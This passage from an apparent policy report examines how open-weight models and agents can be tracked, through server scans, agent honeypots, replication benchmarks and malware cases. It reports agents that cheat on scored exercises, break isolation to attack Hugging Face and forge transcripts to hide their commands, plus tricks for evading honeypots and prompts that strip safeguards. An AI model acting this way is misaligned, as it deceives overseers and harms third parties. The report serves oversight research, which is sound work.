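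Asking the model directly is only a little slower. Messenger's behavioural test used 20 harmful requests and took two to three minutes per model. At that rate, one chip could test all the models in the 10a Labs census in under a month if they were as small as Messenger's, which had at most 9 billion parameters. But a model can be trained to refuse well-known test requests and comply with others, so the test would need new requests.

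### Proving how a model was trained

Cryptographic proof of training would let a developer show where a model came from. The developer would record the training run in a form it cannot later alter, then produce a mathematical proof that this run led to the model's weights. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", anyone can check it without seeing the training data. A developer could use such a proof to show that it had left certain documents out of the training data or applied a particular kind of safety training.

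Casper and colleagues judge this too expensive for models with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data. Current research deals mainly with simple claims, such as whether the training included a given document, but much safety training is hard to describe in a form a computer can verify. The hobbyist who fine-tuned Heron would have to produce another proof for her own changes, and people who remove safeguards have little reason to produce one.

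## Finding running models and agents on the internet

A model on a private computer leaves no public trace, but many owners leave their model servers open to anyone, and researchers can find these by scanning the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-mapping company Censys, counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days running Ollama, a popular program for serving open-weight models. A one-day count found only about 21,100 hosts, and roughly half of those looked like decoys. Scans miss private servers and nearly all of the largest models. Agents are harder to find than model servers because they mostly visit other people's sites instead of accepting incoming connections. Outsiders who find an agent can rarely tell who runs it or how much of its behaviour a person directed.

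### How a scan works

Every machine directly on the internet has a numeric address, and programs on it accept connections through numbered ports. A scanner tries the ports at one address after another and records any replies. Ollama, a program for running models, by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. An owner can change one setting to reach the model from elsewhere, but the server then answers anyone who finds it. Its reply lists the models it holds, with their size, compression format and abilities.

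Suppose the man who runs the compressed copy of Heron at home changes this setting to use the model from his phone, and lets the connection through his router. A scan can now find his server and show that it holds a 4-bit model with 30 billion parameters, listed under whatever name he gave it. The scan can't reveal what he asks the model. If he changes the setting back, his server disappears from the next scan, even if he keeps using the model as much as before.

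A scanner that checks only Ollama's default port, 11434, will miss many servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) covers all 65,535 ports and reports that over 25% of Ollama servers were on other ports. Some owners had apparently chosen unusual ports in the hope of not being found.

### From 175,108 hosts to 1,500

The SentinelLABS scans recorded 7.23 million observations in 130 countries. Thirty-six percent of the hosts appeared only once. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 hosts, accounted for 76% of the observations.

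Censys's one-day count of 21,100 hosts in September 2025 is consistent with the much larger total from the 293-day study. That study's 7.23 million observations average about 24,700 a day, so if its scanners recorded most hosts about once a day, the number online at any moment was close to Censys's count. The 293-day total is larger because some servers vanished and others appeared during that time. Some of this turnover may not be real, since internet providers often give home customers new addresses, and a scan would then count one computer as two hosts.

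| What was counted | Period | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Seen at least once | 293 days | 175,108 |
| Seen more than 100 times | 293 days | about 23,000 |
| Seen on one day | September 2025 | 21,100 |
| The same, without suspected decoys | September 2025 | 10,600 |
| Answered a test question | September 2025 | about 1,500 |

More than half of the 21,100 hosts were on a single Amazon network, which made Censys suspicious. No host at the German company Hetzner offered more than 26 different services, but over 70% of the hosts on the Amazon network offered 49 or more. Few ordinary users run that many services on one machine. Censys concluded that many of these hosts were honeypots, decoy servers that security researchers use to attract and study attackers. Removing every host with more than 45 services cut the count to about 10,600. SentinelLABS mentions no such filter, and 32% of its hosts were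 on the networks of the largest cloud companies, so its total probably includes decoys too.

Censys then asked each remaining server about its purpose and its prompt. About 1,500 answered at least one question. Censys could not tell why the others did not answer, and some may only have been slow.

The best count depends on the purpose. Anyone who finds an open server can use it at the owner's expense, and if the server is in a home, traffic sent through it appears to come from an ordinary household. The 1,500 servers that answered are a better guide than the 175,108 to how much free computing this offers criminals. So are the 5,000 hosts that SentinelLABS identified as capable and dependable, which had an average uptime of 87%.

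### What the servers run

About 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool use, which means their models can write a request for a tool in a standard form. Other software has to carry out the request, and a scan of the model server doesn't show whether the owner has installed any, so the 48% is not a count of agents. SentinelLABS treats the figure as a sign that models are increasingly part of larger systems. It rates tool use as the most serious risk it found, since a model connected to tools can run programs or open files for a stranger.

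At least 201 hosts, or about one in 900, used standard prompts that told the model to ignore its safeguards. This count includes only prompts that the servers exposed, and it leaves out models whose safeguards someone had removed from the weights, because these need no such prompt.

The scans also miss the models that capability testers worry about most. In Censys's count, 87% of running models took up 10 gigabytes or less, enough for about 20 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight. Only about 1% exceeded 50 gigabytes. Kimi K3, the model that completed AISI's simulated network attack, needs about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Companies usually put such models behind a login, and from outside the service looks like any other website. Both studies looked only for Ollama, although large installations often use other programs, such as vLLM.

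Scans are also biased towards careless owners, because they miss systems that are well secured, whether a hospital or a criminal runs them.

### Scattered hosts, few models

The Ollama hosts SentinelLABS found were spread over 4,032 separately managed networks, with no single operator to set rules, watch for abuse or close accounts, but the models on them came from a few developers. SentinelLABS calls this pattern a "governance inversion". Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 ranked first, second and third whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online. Forty-eight percent of the hosts used the same 4-bit compression format.

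If this is right, a developer has most of its influence before release, because its decisions about a model's knowledge and refusal behavior are then copied to thousands of machines that the developer can no longer reach. Uniformity is also a security risk, because a flaw in how one common format handles certain inputs could affect a large share of the hosts at once.

The evidence for concentration is weaker than it looks, though. Ollama users mostly choose from a library of pre-compressed models, so some of the uniformity may come from that library rather than from open-weight models in general. The family labels can also hide the developer. When Censys prompted the servers in its study, the most common reply, about 9% of the total, identified the model as DeepSeek-R1, yet DeepSeek is not among the three leading families in the SentinelLABS study. This is probably because DeepSeek made its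 small R1 models by further training Qwen and Llama models, so a scanner that classifies models by architecture counts them as Qwen or Llama. Classifying them this way is suitable for tracing a software flaw but not for finding out whose safety training a model has had.

A model's output about its own identity is no more reliable. Censys received a response from one Ollama server that identified the model as ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, which is a closed model.

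Finding someone to contact about a server can be difficult too. By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on the networks of telephone and home internet companies. By another, 32% were on home and telecom networks, the same share as on the networks of the largest cloud companies. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% of hosts had no classification. SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous, which is a slight overstatement, because a network without a category may still have a registered operator. But even a known operator may be able to do little, because nobody can switch off a computer in someone's home the way a cloud company can switch off a customer's server.

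### Counting OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer, connects to email, calendars and messaging apps, and carries out tasks through them. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot. By May 2026, five months after work on it began, more than 360,000 people had starred its code on GitHub, making it the site's sixth most-starred project, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Starring a project only bookmarks it, so the count doesn't show how many people installed OpenClaw.

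Researchers have tried to count OpenClaw installations by scanning the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) records a rise from about 1,000 visible installations to 21,639 in less than a week at the end of January. Later counts differ widely.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Installations visible from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, first reports | "tens of thousands" |
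| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard, later figure | more than 135,000 |
| Late March | Reports of "live checks" | about 500,000 or more |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |

SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported SecurityScorecard's first figure. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported the second and noted that it was far higher than other counts from the same day. The number of installations can hardly have multiplied within hours, so much of the increase must come from how SecurityScorecard counted them.

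The two figures from late March differ by a factor of eight. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) explains that the lower one counts hosts that answered Censys's probes that day and whose answers identified them as OpenClaw. The higher one appears in *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, which takes it from other reports. Censys's figure is safer to use because its method is known. CyberDesserts also describes a sharp fall since February, but Censys's own counts tripled between January and March. Part of the fall may therefore come from comparing counts that different companies made using different methods.

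In January, Censys found OpenClaw installations by searching for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". This search misses any copy whose owner has changed the title, and it could miss more if the developer renames the software again. It also misses installations whose owners connect through an encrypted tunnel, as OpenClaw's documentation recommends. Nobody has published how many do. Most of the installations Censys found required an access token, so a stranger couldn't use them without one.

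These counts show little about open-weight models, because OpenClaw is only the software around a model, and an owner can connect it to a closed model by entering an access key. The counts also don't show what each copy can do. An OpenClaw agent can install additional skills from a marketplace or rewrite its own code, so two copies that were identical when installed may have quite different abilities a month later.

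### Who was posting on Moltbook

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) concludes that people were behind most of the posts that attracted attention on Moltbook, a forum meant only for agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days of its opening, accounts there were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and posting manifestos against humanity. The forum seemed to offer a rare view of agents acting in public, and many people took the posts as a sign that machines were developing their own goals.

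Moltbook's claim of 1.5 million agents was misleading. Its unsecured database showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. The same security failure let people post as any agent.

To separate agents acting on their own from those prompted by a person, Li used the timing of their posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and may then visit the forum and post. A person can tell an agent to post at any time. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts:

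CoV = s / m

Here m is the average interval and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the intervals vary. An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours has a CoV of about 0.09. One that posts at intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but a CoV of 1.3. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. The autonomous group was therefore about 1,500 agents, less than 3% of all those in the data. None of the six kinds of post that spread most widely began with a clearly autonomous account. Four other accounts had written 32% of all the comments, posting about 12 seconds apart.

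Li notes that faults in an agent's hosting can also make its timing irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, then loses its connection for 44 hours. If its record contains nine intervals of 4 hours and one of 44, the average is 8 hours, the standard deviation is 12, and the CoV is 1.5. The agent would count as human-influenced even without any human intervention. Moltbook itself was offline for about 44 hours during the study, so the classification is reliable only if an analyst removes such gaps.

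Li uses the shutdown to test the method. Every owner had to reconnect their agents afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, well above the share of such accounts overall. This shows that the owners of irregular accounts were paying closer attention, but not that they dictated the posts. Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-directed to check the results against. The content of posts didn't help tell the two apart either. Promotional language, for example, was about as common in accounts with regular timing as in those with irregular timing. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another study of the forum, holds that nobody can separate human prompting from autonomy using public traces alone.

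Even an agent that posts at perfectly regular times follows a person's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If an owner writes "argue that machines should rule" in such a file, the agent can later post a manifesto without further action from the owner, and Li's method would class the post as autonomous.

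*Form Without Function* (2026) instead examines what changed when Moltbook revised its instructions to agents. Posting volume, spam and voting shifted overnight when the platform imposed hard limits, but agents largely ignored mild guidance. Their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same throughout, so the study attributes these to the underlying models. Separating the platform's effects from the model's may be more useful for oversight than judging whether agents are autonomous, because it indicates whether the platform or the model's developer would have to fix a problem.

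### What agent developers disclose

Documentation from developers could fill some of these gaps, but most publish little about safety. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public sources for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries were blank. According to the index's *Further Details*, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and gave no information about outside testing for 23.

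A blank entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. They gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Disclosure varied greatly between products. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in only one.

Some of the missing information would help website owners recognise agents. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no policy of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only seven had published, stable identifiers that websites can check, and six identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Many agents will therefore look like people in website logs.

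The index covers the part of the field that is easiest to document. It only includes public products that work without any programming, usually made by companies with a large valuation or a wide following. Nearly all the agents depended on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Seven had open-source frameworks, which let outsiders read the code, but two of those (Alibaba's MobileAgent and n8n) had no documented way to stop an agent once it was running. The index only runs to 31 December 2025, just before OpenClaw became popular. An agent that someone has assembled at home from a downloaded model and free software may have no documentation and no company that could provide it.

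### Decoys that attract agents

A monitor can also set up a honeypot and wait for agents to attack it. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes one built by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The honeypot imitates a badly protected server and contains hidden instructions addressed to language models. An ordinary attack program ignores these instructions, but a language model may follow them, which marks the visitor as a potential agent. A fast reply helps rule out a human.

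In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8.1 million attempts and eight potential agents. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million interactions and 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed by the timing test. The 14 are separate attempts from only seven addresses, so there may be fewer than 14 attackers.

These numbers suggest that agents made up a tiny share of random attacks up to the end of 2025, and that this share was not rising. But the test works only on agents that follow instructions planted by a stranger, and developers increasingly train models to ignore such instructions. A careful attacker may also choose targets in advance and never visit a random server. The figures are therefore a minimum, and they predate the much stronger models of 2026.

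*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that don't use planted instructions. They offer something an attacker would want, such as passwords, but first require the visitor to complete a step that reveals how the visitor works. One decoy requires a written explanation of a proposed change before it releases any credentials. Models differ in the wording, order and detail of such explanations, so a program compares each one with samples from known models.

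They measure how well a step separates two attackers by the total variation distance between their answers:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the first and second attacker give answer x. Suppose a login page accepts any username, and one model enters "admin" 70% of the time and "test" 30%, while another enters them 20% and 80% of the time. The distance is ½ × (|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8|) = 0.5. It ranges from 0, when the answers are useless for telling the two apart, to 1, when a single answer is enough. A username is a weaker clue than a paragraph of free text, so the decoys prompt attackers to write text.

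Two of these decoys identified the right model among 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of cases. They used the name an agent gave for its model if that name was plausible, and otherwise relied on the agent's writing. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped identify the model. The decoys can also identify the software around the model. Some agent programs hide passwords from the model, so an agent that tries to log in with a masked password shows that it uses one of these programs. This method identified the right program among four in 92% of runs.

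The writing test always picks the most similar model from a fixed list, which is a problem for open-weight models because modified versions may not be on its list. The test would identify an agent running the hobbyist's version of Heron as Heron if its style had survived her changes, and otherwise as some unrelated model. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

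### Agents without an owner

An agent might also keep running after its owner loses control of it or stops monitoring it. To do so for long, it would have to copy itself to new computers and pay for them. AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests the necessary skills with 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there.

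AISI tested five closed and open models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine groups when given the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to build an installation that would last.

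An agent built on an open-weight model could download the model's weights instead of stealing them. The other steps have probably become easier too, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing ran programs on a cloud machine after someone had compromised the customer renting it.

Hardware is still an obstacle for an agent without an owner. The most capable open models need data-centre chips, and whoever pays for those is likely to notice an agent using them. A smaller model could run on an ordinary computer but would be less able to look after itself. The exposed Ollama servers offer a way round this, since an agent could send its prompts to other people's models and would need to run only a small program itself. A scan would count those servers as usual but would not show that such an agent was using them.

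### An inquiry that had the logs

The fullest account so far of a large group of agents is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns closed models. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them communicated through a system that supplied software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

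OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the agents' improvised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. By matching the two, the investigators could tell which agent had written a message, what task it had been working on and what reasoning had preceded the message. They found that the attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the exercises. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how OpenAI scored the results.

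The records also let METR estimate how much its collection was missing, which an outsider with only a few transcripts could not have done. METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the collection included slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

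The investigators depended on OpenAI throughout. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this sample, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. METR says the additional data greatly improved its understanding. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators could not run the main model involved.

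Central logs were also imperfect. Some agents had found ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such forgeries. The forgeries METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have AI agents analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while.

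If 1,200 people had each run one of these agents on a downloaded copy of Heron, the transcripts would have been on 1,200 computers in many countries, and some owners would have deleted them or never kept any. The message board's operator could still have supplied the messages, and Hugging Face a record of the attack. But without the transcripts, METR could not have connected the messages to the agents' tasks and reasoning, or estimated how much it had missed.

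Volunteers who searched the web for AI agents in September 2026 could not tell in most cases who was running them, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Researchers had reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, were using an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, had his own agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases in those posts. He and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and many lacked independent confirmation. OpenAI acknowledged the activity on the German wiki, but if those agents had been running on downloaded weights, their developer would have had no records to check.

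## Evidence from attacks and incidents

Investigators usually learn that an attacker used an open-weight model from something the attacker left behind, such as a model's name in a malicious file. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that sent prompts to a hosted Qwen model. In November 2026 the FBI reported that DeepSeek models were the most common in attackers' copies of Artex, a hacking agent. Nobody knows how many attacks involve open models, and published cases undercount them because people who run a model privately leave fewer traces than customers of a closed service. AI-assisted attacks rose in autumn 2026, but the rise has several possible causes besides open models.

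### What an attack leaves behind

Suppose a fraudster uses Heron on his own computer to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. His victims can report the emails, but fluent text doesn't show whether a model wrote it, or which one. Most tests that identify a model from its answers require sending it questions, and those that work on existing text need far more than one email.

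Malware that calls a model while it runs leaves more evidence. The program needs an address to send its prompts to, and it often contains the prompts and the model's name. An analyst who obtains the file can read all of these. If the address belongs to a hosted service, the victim's network records may show the connections, and the service may have logged the prompts and the account that sent them.

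An attacker's server can hold the weights, the prompts and the stolen data together, but police have to find and seize it, and its owner may have encrypted or erased the disk. Criminal forums show what people sell and recommend, though sellers can lie about which model they use.

Attackers' own records occasionally leak. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, describe an attack that their employer, the cloud security company Wiz, could follow from both sides because the operator's logs had leaked. Investigators can see what an agent tried from a victim's logs, but they need the operator's logs to see what the person asked for and how much the agent decided by itself. Such leaks come from careless operators, whose attacks may not be typical.

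### LAMEHUG and PromptLock

Two malicious programs from the summer of 2025 show why it matters where an AI model runs. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found the first, LAMEHUG, after receiving reports on 10 July about suspicious emails to government bodies. The senders used compromised accounts and impersonated ministry officials, according to The Hacker News (2025). CERT-UA attributed the campaign with medium confidence to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

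The LAMEHUG malware contained descriptions of tasks to carry out on the victim's computer. It sent these through Hugging Face's programming interface to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which returned commands for collecting system information and documents. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues attackers' methods, lists the model by name. Analysts at Splunk, a security software company, could read the core script of one sample, which was disguised as an image generator.

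IBM's threat researchers warned that this kind of malware might be harder to detect because attackers can change tactics without sending new code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. But defenders could look for its traffic to a model service, which few ministry computers have a reason to contact. The service could have searched its records for other machines using the same account and closed that account. Alibaba, which trained the model, would normally have seen none of this traffic.

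The Slovak security company ESET announced the second program, PromptLock, in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks or steals files and demands payment). ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. PromptLock sent fixed prompts to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, software for running models on one's own hardware, so no outside company handled them. ESET had seen no victims and suspected that PromptLock was an unfinished experiment. Researchers at New York University then said they had built it as a prototype for a study of ransomware.

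| | LAMEHUG | PromptLock |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | gpt-oss-20b |
| Where the model ran | On a hosted service | On a machine the operator controlled |
| What analysts could read in the file | The model's name and the prompts | The model's name and the prompts |
| Who else could have seen the prompts in use | The hosted service | Nobody |
| Known use | Emails to Ukrainian government bodies | University research |

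In both cases, analysts could identify the model because the malware's developers had left its name in the file. An attacker could prevent this by running the model on his own server under a meaningless name. PromptLock also shows that a malware sample does not prove a crime took place. If the researchers had kept quiet, the program might still appear in lists of criminal AI malware.

### Uncensored models in criminal markets

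The most detailed study of the criminal supply is *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, August 2025). The researchers looked for "uncensored" models, meaning any without proper safeguards, and then for the services built on them. They collected 17,104 language models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored". Many had incomplete descriptions, so the researchers linked each model to the models and datasets it came from. A program trained on 2,436 labelled examples used these links to classify the rest. For example, the program would probably class a model as uncensored if it had been fine-tuned on a dataset known to be toxic.

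It classed 11,598 models as uncensored, about three-quarters of them compressed copies. In a test on labelled examples, nearly 99% of the models it flagged as uncensored were labelled that way. But the test was fairly easy, because the safeguarded examples came from established organisations and the others openly advertised their lack of safeguards. The researchers also put 55 harmful requests to 106 of the models. Those classed as uncensored answered 69% of the requests without refusing, compared with 23% for the others.

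The study's download counts are weak evidence of criminal use. Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each, and Mistral-7B-v0.1 had nearly 20 million. But Mistral released that model without moderation for general use, and people download it for all sorts of ordinary work.

Evidence on services is closer to actual misuse. Lin and colleagues began with 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and narrowed these down to 188. They identified the models behind 65 of them by checking settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic. Of those 65, 52 used uncensored open models. The study gives the total number of models behind these services as 543 in one place and 636 in another, but the count of 52 applications is the same in both.

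Of the 52, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code (some offered more than one service). Most also let users choose a safeguarded or closed model, so even a complaint about one of the 52 wouldn't show which model was responsible.

The researchers found 229 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models and judged 14 of them (6%) malicious, none for hacking. 10a Labs later found a share of 25% in its larger collection, but it used a different definition.

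Searches of three criminal forums for the models' names returned 16,106 listings, but only 32 were about uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for commercial criminal chatbots. People who follow this advice no longer use a service that researchers can find, so even a few listings could lead to a lot of use that researchers don't see.

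Despite its title, the study mostly documents what people offer, and much of that is sexual content, which may or may not be illegal. It doesn't count victims or completed crimes.

### Synthetic abuse images

The evidence that offenders use open models is stronger for images of child sexual abuse. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under British law. Offenders discussed using openly available image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which can run offline.

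Investigators can count this crime without knowing which model an offender used, because the image itself is illegal. This makes the record better than the one for phishing, where the AI's part in the crime may leave no trace. However, the count covers only images that offenders shared on one forum. An image alone seldom proves which model produced it, so investigators rely on offenders' discussions and the software on seized computers to identify the model.

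Lin and colleagues describe Muah.AI, a text role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. The service had hidden the origin of two open models by renaming them, but the researchers identified the models from users' conversations on Discord. Journalists had reported that some prompts on the service described child sexual abuse, and the company had begun to remove those prompts.

### Artex and the attacks of autumn 2026

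Artex is a program that directs AI agents to look for and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. A Chinese security engineer published it in the summer of 2026 as a tool for organisations to test their own defences, and attackers soon adopted it. He removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained in circulation.

The FBI issued an alert on 13 November. According to Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints part of the alert, attackers had used Artex against South Korean financial institutions and taken personal information on about 67,000 people. Some intrusions had taken under three hours from first targeting to privileged access.

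Artex, like OpenClaw, works with both closed and open models, so a headline about an "open-source AI tool" may have nothing to do with open weights. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the FBI found mostly Chinese models in attackers' own installations, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. According to the FBI, attackers chose these models because they were capable enough, were relatively cheap, and showed no noticeable guardrails when the work was presented as a security test.

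This finding is unusually direct evidence of which models attackers prefer. It also suggests that attackers may prefer a cheap, adequate model to the strongest one, which tests of the capability lag would not reveal. But it doesn't show whether attackers ran downloaded copies or paid DeepSeek or another provider for access.

Some attackers used other people's accounts. Greig reports that Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using Artex to steal access keys for AI models, then using those keys to run agents that searched for more. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the agents inadvertently described their attacks to Amazon. To a model provider, such traffic would appear to come from the customer whose key was stolen.

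Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC attributed attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks such as Artex, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The NCSC found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

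The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. An agent can try every entry point in a large network for very little money, and it may find in minutes a forgotten password or key that would once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect. The NCSC warns that this could change if later frameworks put more weight on stealth, and incident counts would then become less complete as the attacks became more dangerous.

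### Which attacks get counted

Providers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish reports on customers they have caught misusing their models. These reports draw on records that no company has for a model run on a private computer.

Suppose that attackers carry out 1,000 attacks with closed models and 1,000 with open ones. Investigators identify the model in 10% of the first group and 1% of the second. The public record then contains 100 closed-model cases and 10 open-model cases, so open models appear to account for 9% of the attacks when they really account for half. In general, if there are *a* open-model attacks and *b* closed-model attacks, and investigators identify the model in fractions *p* and *q* of them,

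open models' share of reported cases = *ap* / (*ap* + *bq*).

Nobody can correct the published share because *p* and *q* are unknown. The rates also change over time. If defenders learn to recognise Artex, reported cases will rise even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Other errors push the numbers up. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet at some point between 1 June and 24 November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the code. Some of these panels belong to researchers and to companies testing their own security. The FBI's earlier figure of about 1,600 comes from a single period in early November, so the two figures do not show a fivefold increase. The FBI gave no number of incidents in its December notice.

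Reports of even well-documented incidents often don't identify the model. The European Commission confirmed that attackers had used an AI tool against it in October 2026 but did not name the tool. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the EU's own security team had identified the tool as Artex. Neither the Commission nor Politico said which model was connected to the tool, so the incident cannot be counted as involving either an open-weight or a closed model.

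### Did open models cause the rise?

The timing of the increase in attacks fits open models being the cause, but it fits other explanations just as well. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out between June and August 2026, shortly before the NCSC saw attacks increase, and Artex appeared the same summer. Attackers could have become more active because they had better models, because they had better software for directing them, such as Artex, or because only the combination was enough.

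The official record is also more mixed than the warnings suggest. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both reports can be true, because the AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. Attackers may also have switched to AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than attacks overall.

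Coincidental timing can also mislead. The FBI published its November alert during a run of outages at Microsoft, American airports and several banks, but officials linked none of the outages to Artex, as Stanton (2026) notes in *What is ARTEX?*.

Estimating what open models add to attacks requires knowing what attackers would have done without them. Some would have bought resold access or used stolen keys, as the NCSC and Amazon found others already doing. Those routes take money or effort, and a provider can cut off the access once it notices. Open models have probably made attacks cheaper and harder to interrupt, but no published evidence shows how many attacks happened only because of them.

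## Tracking training by its computing power

The computing power used in training can give warning of a model's capabilities before the model exists, whereas attacks reveal them only after someone has used it. The European Union attaches legal duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and California to those trained with more than 10²⁶. Runs of that size have so far needed data centres large enough to be visible in satellite images. Training on computers connected over the ordinary internet could make such runs harder to notice, but the largest well-documented run of this kind used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known centralised run, and a company coordinated it. A more immediate weakness of the thresholds is that developers can improve models in ways that a FLOP count captures poorly.

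### What the thresholds count

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is about 170 times higher, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ about 1,700 times.

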